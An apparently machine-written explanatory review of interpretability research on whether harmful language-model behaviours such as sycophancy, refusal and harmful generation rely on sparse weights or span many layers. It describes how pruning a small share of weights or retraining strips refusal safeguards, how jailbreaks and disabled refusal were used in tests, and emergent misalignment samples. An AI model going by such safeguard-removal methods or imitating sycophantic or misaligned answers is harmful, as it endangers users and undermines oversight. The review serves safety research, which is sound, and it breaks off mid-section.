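# Are harmful behaviours in neural networks confined to sparse pathways or spread across layers?

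## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models sometimes lie, flatter, write toxic text or help with dangerous requests. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal parts, want to know how these behaviours arise inside the model. They may come from a short chain of parts that a researcher could name one by one, or from small contributions by a very large number of parts throughout the network.

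Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's view whether or not it is right, is a simple example of a harmful behaviour. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice science questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The model correctly answers helium to one of these questions, but it switches to hydrogen, which is option B, if the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)".

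A short-chain account of the switch is roughly that a few components in the first half of the network copy the user's opinion to the position where the model is about to write its answer. Some later components, which normally retrieve the answer, would then use the copied opinion and retrieve hydrogen instead. Disabling the components that copy the opinion would make the model answer helium again and otherwise leave it working as before.

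If the behaviour is diffuse, thousands of components in nearly every layer each tilt the scores slightly towards whatever the user believes. Disabling twenty of them would do almost nothing, and disabling enough to restore helium as the answer would probably damage other things the model does.

Chen and colleagues found something close to the short chain in Llama. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are similar in size, a broader set of components carried the opinion. So the answer can differ between models even when the behaviour and method are the same.

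### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. A stack of layers (or blocks) then updates this vector. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and each part reads the vector and adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation:

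x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

Since every step is an addition, the final vector is the sum of what each component added, and a researcher can ask how much each one contributed to the score for hydrogen. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out another consequence in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using toy models with at most two layers. Whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so layer 3 can pass information directly to layer 28. A pathway through a transformer therefore need not run through neighbouring layers.

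The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token position to another. In the helium case, at least one head has to move the user's opinion to the later position of the answer, because the MLP cannot move information between positions. An MLP neuron acts on one token position at a time. When it responds to a pattern in the vector at that position, it adds its own vector to it.

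A claim that a behaviour involves "few" parts means little unless the reader knows which parts the researcher counted, because models have far more neurons than heads. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and 28,672 neurons, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). That makes 5,120 heads and about 2.3 million neurons, so ten heads are 0.2% of the heads, while ten neurons are 0.0004% of the neurons.

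### Features and directions

Neurons are also awkward units because many of them respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. An activation is the value that a component takes while the model runs. Each combination of neurons is a direction, which is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. A feature is a pattern of activation with an interpretable meaning.

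To find features, researchers usually train an auxiliary model called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so on any given input nearly all the f's are zero. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and studied 4,096 features that came out of it. A transcoder is a close relative. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the two, an SAE reconstructs the vector that it takes in, while a transcoder reconstructs the output of an MLP, so it stands in for a step of computation.

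Whether a behaviour counts as sparse or diffuse can depend on the unit used to describe it. A behaviour that follows a single direction is as sparse as possible when measured in directions, but it is also diffuse when measured in neurons if that direction has small components on thousands of them.

### Testing what a part does

Finding a property in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) point out in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a representation can predict a behaviour without helping to cause it. Researchers therefore intervene on the model to test for causation. The bluntest method is ablation, which means removing a part, or its contribution, to see what changes, often by setting the part's activation to zero or to its average. However, a part may do several jobs, and ablation stops them all.

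Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces one part's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that part carries information about the landmark. The method does not pick out parts that deal with English grammar, or with the fact that a place name should come next, because both prompts require them equally. A refinement called path patching sends the copied activation to only one chosen later part, which tests the connection between two parts instead of a part alone.

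Chen and colleagues used patching to find out when the user's opinion arrives. They took the vector at the last token from the run without an opinion and copied it, one layer at a time, into the run with the opinion. Their measure was

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

where Δ is the score of the original answer (helium) minus the score of the user's answer (hydrogen). At 0 the copying has changed nothing, and at 1 the original answer is fully back. Recovery began to rise around layer 12 of 32. For comparison they ran prompts with no opinion in which two answer labels had simply changed places, and there recovery stayed near zero until layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. The opinion is thus in place several layers before the model settles on anything.

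A set of parts is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if keeping or activating only those parts produces the behaviour. Neither implies the other, as an example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose component C works only when A and B both work. Breaking either A or B then breaks C, so a researcher who breaks parts one at a time will find all three. Repairing A alone in a broken model does nothing, because B is still broken. If C instead needs only one of the two, repairing either restores C, but breaking either has no effect because the other still works. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that A and B do not matter.

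Real models contain redundant arrangements of this second sort, in which any of several parts can stand in for the others. Some "backup" heads become active only when a researcher ablates the heads that normally do the job. They tend to compensate for part of the lost performance, about 70% in one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so ablation makes the original heads look less important than they are but still shows that they matter. Much of the work on harmful behaviour relies on removing parts of a model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) delete a tiny share of a model's weights and state explicitly that their results establish necessity but not sufficiency.

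### Four questions in one

"Sparse pathways or spread across layers" sounds like a single choice, but it combines at least four questions that can have different answers.

- How many parts does the behaviour involve? It is sparse if it involves a small fraction of the available parts, wherever they lie.
- How many layers do those parts span? The behaviour is localised in depth if they all sit in a short run of consecutive layers.
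- How do the parts connect? They might form a chain or a branching tree, or they might all act on the output side by side.
- Can a researcher remove them with little damage to other abilities? If so, the behaviour is separable.

People most often confuse the number of parts a behaviour uses with the number of layers it spans. Suppose a model has 32 layers with about 11,000 MLP neurons in each, roughly 350,000 in all, and a harmful behaviour uses 20 of these neurons, one in each layer from 6 to 25. The behaviour is extremely sparse, yet it spans well over half the network's layers, so no single layer could be called the "harmful layer". The table compares this case with three other possibilities for the same model.

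| Neurons involved | Share of all neurons | Layers spanned | Sparse? | Localised in depth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, one in each of layers 6 to 25 | 0.006% | 20 | Yes | No |
| 20, all in layers 14 and 15 | 0.006% | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Every neuron in layers 14 to 16 | 9% | 3 | No | Yes |
| Half the neurons in every layer | 50% | 32 | No | No |

The table doesn't show how the neurons are connected, and the same count and depth can occur with different connections. If the neuron in layer 6 drives the one in layer 7, and so on up to layer 25, removing any one of the 20 stops the behaviour. If all 20 add equally and directly to the output, removing one reduces the effect by a twentieth.

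Published results differ in a similar way. *NeuronTune* (2025) maps 2,000 "safety neurons" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and finds them in all 32 layers, with a peak around layer 13 and another concentration later on. It also maps 2,000 "utility neurons" for comparison, so the number is probably a convenient cut-off rather than a natural boundary. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of ten models that take images as well as text, reports only 48 to 130 safety neurons per model for text requests, about 0.01% of the total, concentrated in the middle layers. The two papers select neurons differently, which may explain some of the contrast.

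Whether a behaviour looks separable depends on what else the researcher checks. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two models, about one weight in ten million. Sycophancy fell, while reading comprehension, factual recall and coding stayed close to their old level. However, the models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the model's first answer was wrong and the source was right. Behavioural tests of commercial models show a similar link, in that the model that deferred more to users also deferred more to credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source took the same position, the figures were 27% and 98%. Sycophancy may therefore be harder to separate from the useful habit of accepting correction than from coding ability.

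### Harm, recognition and refusal

Recognising that a request is harmful, refusing it, and generating the harmful answer are three things a model can do when a user asks for help with something dangerous, and they are easily confused. Developers train models to refuse. A model that never refuses may still produce something useless, so failing to refuse is not the same as generating a harmful answer.

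Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while activations a few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, group by whether the model will refuse. They then pushed the activations for harmless requests along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in turn, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The first push changed the answer to yes, while the second generally left it at no, even though it makes a model refuse harmless requests. A model can therefore refuse a request it represents as harmless, or accept one it represents as harmful.

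The two also seem to have different origins. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared stages in the training of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The directions that encode moral content form during pretraining, the long first stage on general text, and in the finished model their cosine similarity to their earlier versions is about 0.76 (1 would mean no change). For the refusal direction it is only 0.155, so later training created most of that direction. Refusal in OLMo-3 appears to depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of the broader moral content. This may not hold in general, since a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B suggested the opposite.

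Much of the evidence people offer about harmful behaviour is actually about refusal. For example, ablating the safety neurons in the study of image-and-text models lowers the rate of refusal, which shows where part of the safeguard is but not where a harmful answer would come from. Orgad and colleagues found refusal in a short run of consecutive layers and harmful generation spread more widely, so a reader who inferred the location of harmful generation from that of refusal would be wrong about which layers are involved.

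Recognition also matters in sycophancy, although sycophancy involves no refusal. When a model agrees that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it may have failed to register the error, or it may have registered the error and later components produced agreement anyway. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues for the second explanation in twelve models, partly because silencing a small set of heads changes how often a model defers but hardly changes its factual accuracy.

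### Why the answer matters

The question matters partly for monitoring. If a few features or directions reliably accompany a harmful behaviour, a developer can watch them while the model runs. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor from the harmfulness signal. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past one model's refusal, it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. Such a monitor will miss harm that arises by a route it does not cover, so it is less reliable when several routes can produce the same behaviour.

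Targeted repair requires the parts to be separable as well as few. Otherwise the repair will also remove something useful, as it did with the models that stopped accepting corrections. Auditing is perhaps the most demanding use. To certify that a model cannot do something, an auditor must rule out every way the model could do it, and finding one set of necessary parts is not enough.

Nearly all the evidence comes from language models, mostly models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and public weights. Researchers can't delete a model's weights or copy its activations without access to them. Shapira and colleagues could question Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but they had to run their deletion experiment on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

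## What deleting weights shows

Deleting weights means setting them to zero. The method is blunt, but unlike patching it needs no matched prompts or chosen token position, because the weights stay at zero whatever the prompt. Orgad and colleagues used deletion to find which weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once something has bypassed its refusal. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

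The technique comes from an earlier study of refusal, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), in which Wei, Huang and colleagues deleted weights from two Llama 2 chat models. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse from 0 to over 90%. In the smaller model, average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. The 3% estimate applies to refusal, so it doesn't show how many weights a model needs to produce a harmful answer.

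### Scoring and selecting weights

Orgad and colleagues began with 412 harmful requests and the answers that each model gave when they had disabled its refusals. For each answer they computed the loss, L = −log p(answer | request), which is low when the model finds the answer likely. The importance score of a weight W is

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

averaged over the examples. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as W changes. Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −W × ∂L/∂W, which is −I(W). If a weight scores −0.3, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.3 and make the harmful answer less likely. A positive score marks a weight that works against the harmful answer, and the method leaves those weights alone. A single forward and backward pass per example gives the scores of all the weights at once, which is why the method can handle billions of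 them. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) pursues a similar aim with a score that needs no gradients.

Many of the weights that support a harmful answer also support ordinary writing. To protect these, the researchers scored every weight a second time on 412 harmless instructions and answers, ignoring the sign, since a strong influence in either direction is worth keeping. They then deleted the set

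S(p, q) = (top share q on harmful answers) − (top share p on harmless answers)

where the minus sign means that any weight on both lists stays in the model. Here is an invented example with five weights.

| Weight | Value W | ∂L/∂W, harmful answers | I(W), harmful answers | Size of I(W), harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
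| D | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Suppose the researcher lists the three weights that most support harmful answers (A, B and C) and protects the two that matter most for harmless ones (A and D). A is on both lists, so the researcher deletes only B and C, even though A contributes more to harmful answers than either of them. Deleting B and C should raise the loss on the harmful answers by about 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42, which makes such an answer about 0.66 times as likely as before, since e^−0.42 ≈ 0.66.

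The actual settings for Llama were q = 0.004% and p = 0.07%, or about 320,000 candidates for deletion and 5.6 million protected weights. Across the three models, the final deletions were roughly 0.0005 to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model of Llama's size. If that range holds for Llama, subtracting the protected weights removed at least three quarters of the candidates. Most of the weights that best support harmful answers would then be weights the model also needs for ordinary text.

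### The effect on harmful answers

For the main tests, the researchers used new requests about malware, physical harm, hate speech, privacy violations and adult content. They used eight known ways of getting round the model's refusals, because a model that refuses may still be able to write the answer. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers that complied and gave specific, relevant information.

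Deletion cut the scores in all three models. In one comparison, where the attack bypassed refusal without altering any weights, Llama's score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 0.17 to 0.00. Part of this drop came from the models refusing again. When the researchers disabled refusal as well, the models often produced repetitive or broken text instead of usable answers. Deletion also cut harmful responses by more than 99% in every model when the researchers translated the requests into nine other languages, from Chinese to Javanese, and added an instruction that made the attack stronger.

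The size of the effect depends on the test, though. With refusal disabled and the strongest combination of attacks on the new requests, deletion lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 0.46 after deletion. Deletion also failed to lower Llama's score when the prompt contained 16 examples of harmful compliance. The altered model scored 0.245 and the original 0.218, whereas both altered Qwen models stayed below 0.05 throughout. Llama can evidently produce harmful answers without the deleted weights when the prompt contains enough examples to follow.

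Orgad and colleagues found that different kinds of harm depend on some of the same weights. They deleted weights based on their scores for one category of harmful request, then tested the model on another category, excluding any request that belonged to both. For example, when they scored weights on malware and tested on privacy, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. Deleting the weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, and almost every pair of categories showed the same effect. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially but had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions.

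To test whether any deletion of this size would have the same effect, the researchers deleted random weights, matching the original set in the number taken from each weight matrix and in the sizes of the weights. Neither harmful answers nor general ability changed. This is a strong control because it rules out the amount of deletion as the cause.

They also protected the top-scoring weights and deleted the next group in the ranking. This reduced harmful answers, but always by less than deleting the top group did. In Llama the difference was modest, and deleting the lower-ranked group damaged instruction following more. In the Qwen models, deleting the top group was much more effective, at least under strong attacks. The ranking therefore helps identify which weights matter more for harmful answers, but nothing suggests a sharp cutoff below which weights stop contributing to them.

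### What else the deletion damages

General ability fell a little. Accuracy on trivia questions went from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and average accuracy on a set of reasoning and language tests fell by four or five percentage points. Instruction following fell most, largely because the altered models refused too often.

Standard tests can miss damage in topics close to the forbidden ones, so Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about personal finance. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as how to profit from inside information, and may use some of the same weights to answer legitimate questions.

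| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Answers with an apology, before | Answers with an apology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0% | 1.4% | 0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 45.9% |

The Qwen models mostly apologised and then answered anyway. Llama stopped giving financial advice in most cases, which would make it useless as a financial assistant. The deleted weights may be more involved in answering the sort of request the model was trained to decline than in harm itself. That would also help to explain why they contribute to such different kinds of harm.

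The models could still recognise harm, though less accurately. Llama still labelled nearly all harmful requests as harmful, but it also labelled 32% of harmless counterparts as harmful, up from 2%. The 14-billion Qwen model recognised 90% of harmful requests, down from 99%. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, both models refused almost every time, although Qwen had refused only 1% of such questions before the deletion. Once the researchers got round these refusals, the explanations scored 4.2 out of 5 for Llama (4.6 before) and 3.9 for Qwen (5.0 before). Orgad and colleagues describe recognition and explanation as largely intact. That is fair compared with the collapse of harmful generation, but the drop in Qwen's explanations is not trivial.

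### Separability and the selection rule

The method looks for weights that harmful answers need and ordinary tasks do not, so the weights it finds are, unsurprisingly, fairly separable. Wei and colleagues showed how much this depends on subtracting the weights that ordinary tasks also need. When they skipped that step and deleted the 0.01% of weights with the highest scores for refusal, the model lost its safeguard, but its general accuracy also fell from 58% to about 35%. The weights that matter most to refusal are therefore not separable from general ability, and only those left after the subtraction can be deleted with little loss of accuracy. The same is probably true of harmful generation, given how many candidates the subtraction seems to have removed in Llama.

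The rule does not isolate every ability, however. Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions and many settings of p and q. In all three models, any setting that reduced factual accuracy also reduced the ability to write harmful answers, roughly in proportion. The procedure therefore isolated harmful generation but not factual recall, although one comparison can't show how unusual harmful generation is in this respect. Factual recall is also a very broad ability, and a narrower one might have been easier to isolate.

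Attempts to isolate the recognition of harm gave different results in different models. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, deleting weights removed this ability and left most others in place. In Llama, it declined along with trivia accuracy and coherent writing, and harsher deletion made all three collapse at the same time.

All this evidence concerns whether the harmful behaviour needs the deleted weights, not whether those weights are enough to produce it. Orgad and colleagues state that keeping only the selected weights and setting the rest to zero makes the model collapse, as one would expect, since a harmful answer also needs grammar, facts and the ability to follow instructions. The other weights that the behaviour needs may be almost entirely the same ones the model uses for ordinary writing. Even the deleted weights are not always necessary, as Llama's recovery on prompts full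 of examples shows.

A low score does not prove that a weight plays no role, either. The formula estimates the effect of removing each weight on its own, so it can miss redundant weights, and many more weights may take part in harmful generation than were deleted. Different selection rules can also select different weights. The researchers removed refusal from Llama in two ways, and the two sets of deleted weights overlapped by only 0.02%.

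### Few weights across many layers

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether refusal and harmful generation are each confined to a small range of layers. They reasoned that if refusal acts as a gate in front of the model's abilities, the computation should pass through it at one point, so deleting weights in a short run of layers should be enough to remove refusal. They then asked whether harmful generation has a similar bottleneck.

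For each behaviour, they started with the weights they had already selected across the whole model. They deleted only the selected weights in a given range of consecutive layers and compared the result with deleting all of them. A range counted as successful if deleting its selected weights gave a StrongREJECT score within 0.05 of the score for the full deletion. They decided in advance to call a behaviour localised only if a successful range covered no more than a quarter of the layers.

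The researchers first tested each half of the model. If one half succeeded, they split it again and continued until neither part succeeded, then trimmed single layers from both ends of the last successful range. If neither half of the model succeeded, they tried all the other ranges of the same length, in case the important layers spanned the middle. When one of these succeeded, they searched inside it for a range half as long. The table gives the shortest successful ranges, counting layers from 0.

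| Model | Layers in model | Shortest range for refusal | Shortest range for harmful generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 11 to 15 (5 layers, 16%) | 2 to 17 (16 layers, 50%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 24 to 29 (6 layers, 12%) | None up to half the model |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 40 to 46 (7 layers, 11%) | None up to half the model |

Refusal easily met the test in all three models, and studies of directions in activations also place it in the intermediate layers. Harmful generation failed the test in all three models. The scores from that search show by how much it failed, with lower scores meaning less harmful.

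| Model | Full deletion | First half only | Second half only | Best run of half the layers | Best run of a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.32 (layers 2 to 17) | 0.61 (layers 6 to 13) |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.36 (layers 15 to 38) | Not tried |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 (layers 32 to 63) | Not tried |

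In Llama, the weights that matter lie mostly in the first half of the layers. Deleting the weights in that half missed the 0.40 threshold by only 0.01, while deleting those in the second half left the score at 0.67, the same as in the unaltered model. But the first half is 16 layers, and deleting the weights in any eight consecutive layers within the successful range had little effect. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, even deleting the weights in the best run of 24 layers left a score of 0.36, nearly three times the score after the full deletion.

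Harmful generation in these models is therefore sparse but spread across many layers. Deleting about one weight in 100,000, or fewer, is enough to disrupt it, and those weights are in at least half of the layers.

The Qwen result also counts against a simple chain, because breaking a chain in either half of the 14-billion-parameter model would have been enough. Deleting the weights in one half alone left a score of 0.63 or more, close to the unaltered model's 0.64 on a similar test, while deleting them in both halves lowered it to 0.13. We would expect this pattern if each half could make up for damage to the other, but it could also arise if small amounts of damage add up until the text suddenly becomes incoherent. The search doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

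The contrast with refusal is less clear than it appears in the table. For the refusal search, Orgad and colleagues used the selection method of Wei and colleagues, which removes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own. By a rough calculation, five layers' share of those weights could still be hundreds of times larger than the entire set for harmful generation. The refusal search could therefore delete far more weights within a few layers. Orgad and colleagues also kept their original selection fixed, so a new and larger selection within a few layers might still stop harmful answers.

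### Alignment training, model size and relearning

Alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, seems to make harmful generation easier to separate from a model's other abilities. Orgad and colleagues tested how much they could reduce harmful answers by deleting weights before and after this training, while limiting the loss of trivia accuracy. When they allowed accuracy to fall by up to 10 percentage points, they could cut Llama's harmfulness score by 57% before alignment training and by 95% after it.

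The intermediate versions of OLMo-3 allow a finer comparison. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness within the same permitted loss of 10 points.

| Stage of OLMo-3-7B | Reduction, refusal bypassed | Reduction, refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
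| Base model | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Further pretraining | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, deleting the weights reduces harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse more, from 46% of harmful requests to 96%. Most of the reduction disappears when refusal is disabled. Deletion impairs the writing of harmful answers itself only after preference optimisation. Orgad and colleagues infer that training first adds a refusal gate and later gathers some of what harmful answers need into a small set of weights. Their results from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, are consistent with this. Deletion reduced its harmful answers by 90%, but by only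 40% when they disabled refusal.

These comparisons can't isolate the cause, because each version of OLMo-3 has had more training of every kind than the one before it. Orgad and colleagues say that only a controlled experiment could settle whether preference optimisation is responsible. The Qwen models don't show the contrast. Their pretrained versions already allowed reductions above 95%, but they also refused or added warnings to 40 to 48% of the harmful requests, so the researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included examples of alignment.

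Separability also varied with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, harmful generation was not separable in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, separable with considerable side effects at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. It is unknown whether this trend continues in the far larger models that companies now offer.

Deletion does not remove what the model knows. After further training on just 30 harmful examples, the altered models regained part of their ability to write harmful answers, though these answers often lacked substance. Asked for a tool that generates fake reviews, the original model, after the same training, produced a full specification, while the altered one gave the tool a name and a one-line description. The StrongREJECT grader still scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, respectively. A second grader, which rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious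 user, gave the original models a median of 9 out of 10 and the altered ones lower scores overall. Even so, a small amount of training can build a partial substitute for the deleted weights. Wei and colleagues found a similar problem when they froze weights instead of deleting them. They froze the weights most important to refusal, but the safeguard still failed after they trained the model on harmless examples. They suspect that training creates new routes around it.

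### Emergent misalignment

In a separate experiment, Orgad and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Their examples contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. For each kind, they trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and collected its answers to 1,000 further questions. They used those answers to score the original model's weights, deleted weights selected using those scores, and only then trained the altered model on the same 5,000 examples.

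An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and outside the subject of the training. For instance, after training on bad medical advice, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with no weights deleted responded to "I've had enough of my husband" by suggesting stealing from him to gain leverage. The model with deleted weights suggested couples therapy.

Deletion reduced such answers, while deleting random weights did not. The altered models still learned to give bad advice on the subject they had trained on, and a grader rated that advice practically as bad as that of ordinary models with the same training. The deleted weights therefore affect how far the behaviour spreads, rather than whether the models learn it. In most cases, deleting weights found from one subject also reduced the spread after training on another, so the three kinds of training rely partly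 on the same weights. A shared mechanism would fit with other work that traces emergent misalignment to "persona" features in activations. Some deletions had side effects, and one clearly made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model worse at coding.

The weights that contribute to emergent misalignment are largely different from the ones for harmful answers. When the researchers deleted the weights for harmful generation and then ran the same narrow training, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. The ICML 2026 conference lists an earlier abstract of the work under the title *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. That abstract claimed that the concentration of harmful abilities in a few weights explains emergent misalignment, because training that engages those weights in one area can trigger bad behaviour in others. The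 current abstract claims only that a sparse set of weights contributes to emergent misalignment, and the title no longer includes the word "unified".

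## What changing neurons and whole layers shows

Changing activations affects only a single run of the model, unlike deleting weights, so researchers can measure what a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer contributes to a particular answer. Much of this work uses causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for studying cause and effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on their health and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

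In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug, the output to the patient's health, and any internal part can be the mediator. Measuring an indirect effect means doing activation patching.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought the method to language models with a study of gender bias, mainly in OpenAI's GPT-2. For a prompt such as "The nurse said that", they measured

y = p(he) / p(she)

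In their example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised y to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the indirect effect of one part, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, gave that part the activation it has when the prompt contains "man", and measured how much y rose.

They tested attention heads on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the smallest standard GPT-2, which has 144 heads in 12 layers, patching ten heads had as much effect as patching all of them. The first six heads that the selection procedure chose were in layers 4 and 5. At least among attention heads, bias in this task was therefore sparse and fairly localised in depth.

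The effect was also sparse among neurons, but at a different depth. Patching about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching all of them, and 57% of those were in the word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) or the first layer. However, these "neurons" are the individual numbers in the running vector, not MLP neurons, and the researchers patched them at the word "nurse". Patching the earliest layers at that position comes close to swapping the word, so we would expect a strong early effect.

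The study also shows that testing parts one at a time is risky, because parts that do almost nothing alone can have a large effect together. In the same small model, the separate effects of all the neurons add up to 4.0, while patching them all at once has an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy. Some of it may be simple arithmetic, because y is a ratio and small percentage increases compound. If 1,000 units each raise y by 0.4%, their separate effects add up to 4, but together they multiply y by about 54.

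### Harmful requests, from layers down to neurons

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied mediation analysis to harmful requests in six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that differs by a few words, such as a tutorial on making a bomb and a tutorial on making a book. They then patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful run and computed

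IE = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

Each P is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences across all tokens. The indirect effect (IE) is the distance between the two outputs before the patch minus the distance after it. Here is an invented example with only three possible tokens.

| Next token | Harmless prompt | Harmful prompt | Harmful prompt, part A patched | Harmful prompt, part B patched |
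|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| "The" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Distance from harmless | 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Indirect effect | | | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Patching part A moves the output towards the harmless output, so A has a positive effect. Patching part B moves it in a different direction, which gives a negative effect.

The example also shows a problem with the measure. The model mostly refuses the harmful prompt, and patching A makes it refuse less. Ganguli and Moraffah interpret a positive effect as a contribution to harmful generation, but in a model that refuses, the patched part may just as well belong to the safeguard, or could even be one that distinguishes bombs from books.

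Ganguli and Moraffah found that patching whole layers had effects near zero in the middle of the network, positive effects in the late layers and negative effects in the last layer. When they patched the MLP and attention parts separately, the positive effects came from late MLPs. These effects reached about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2. The effects of attention parts were mostly near zero, but strongly negative in the first layer. They conclude that early layers register that a prompt is harmful, late MLPs produce a signal about it, and a few neurons in the last layer act as a gate.

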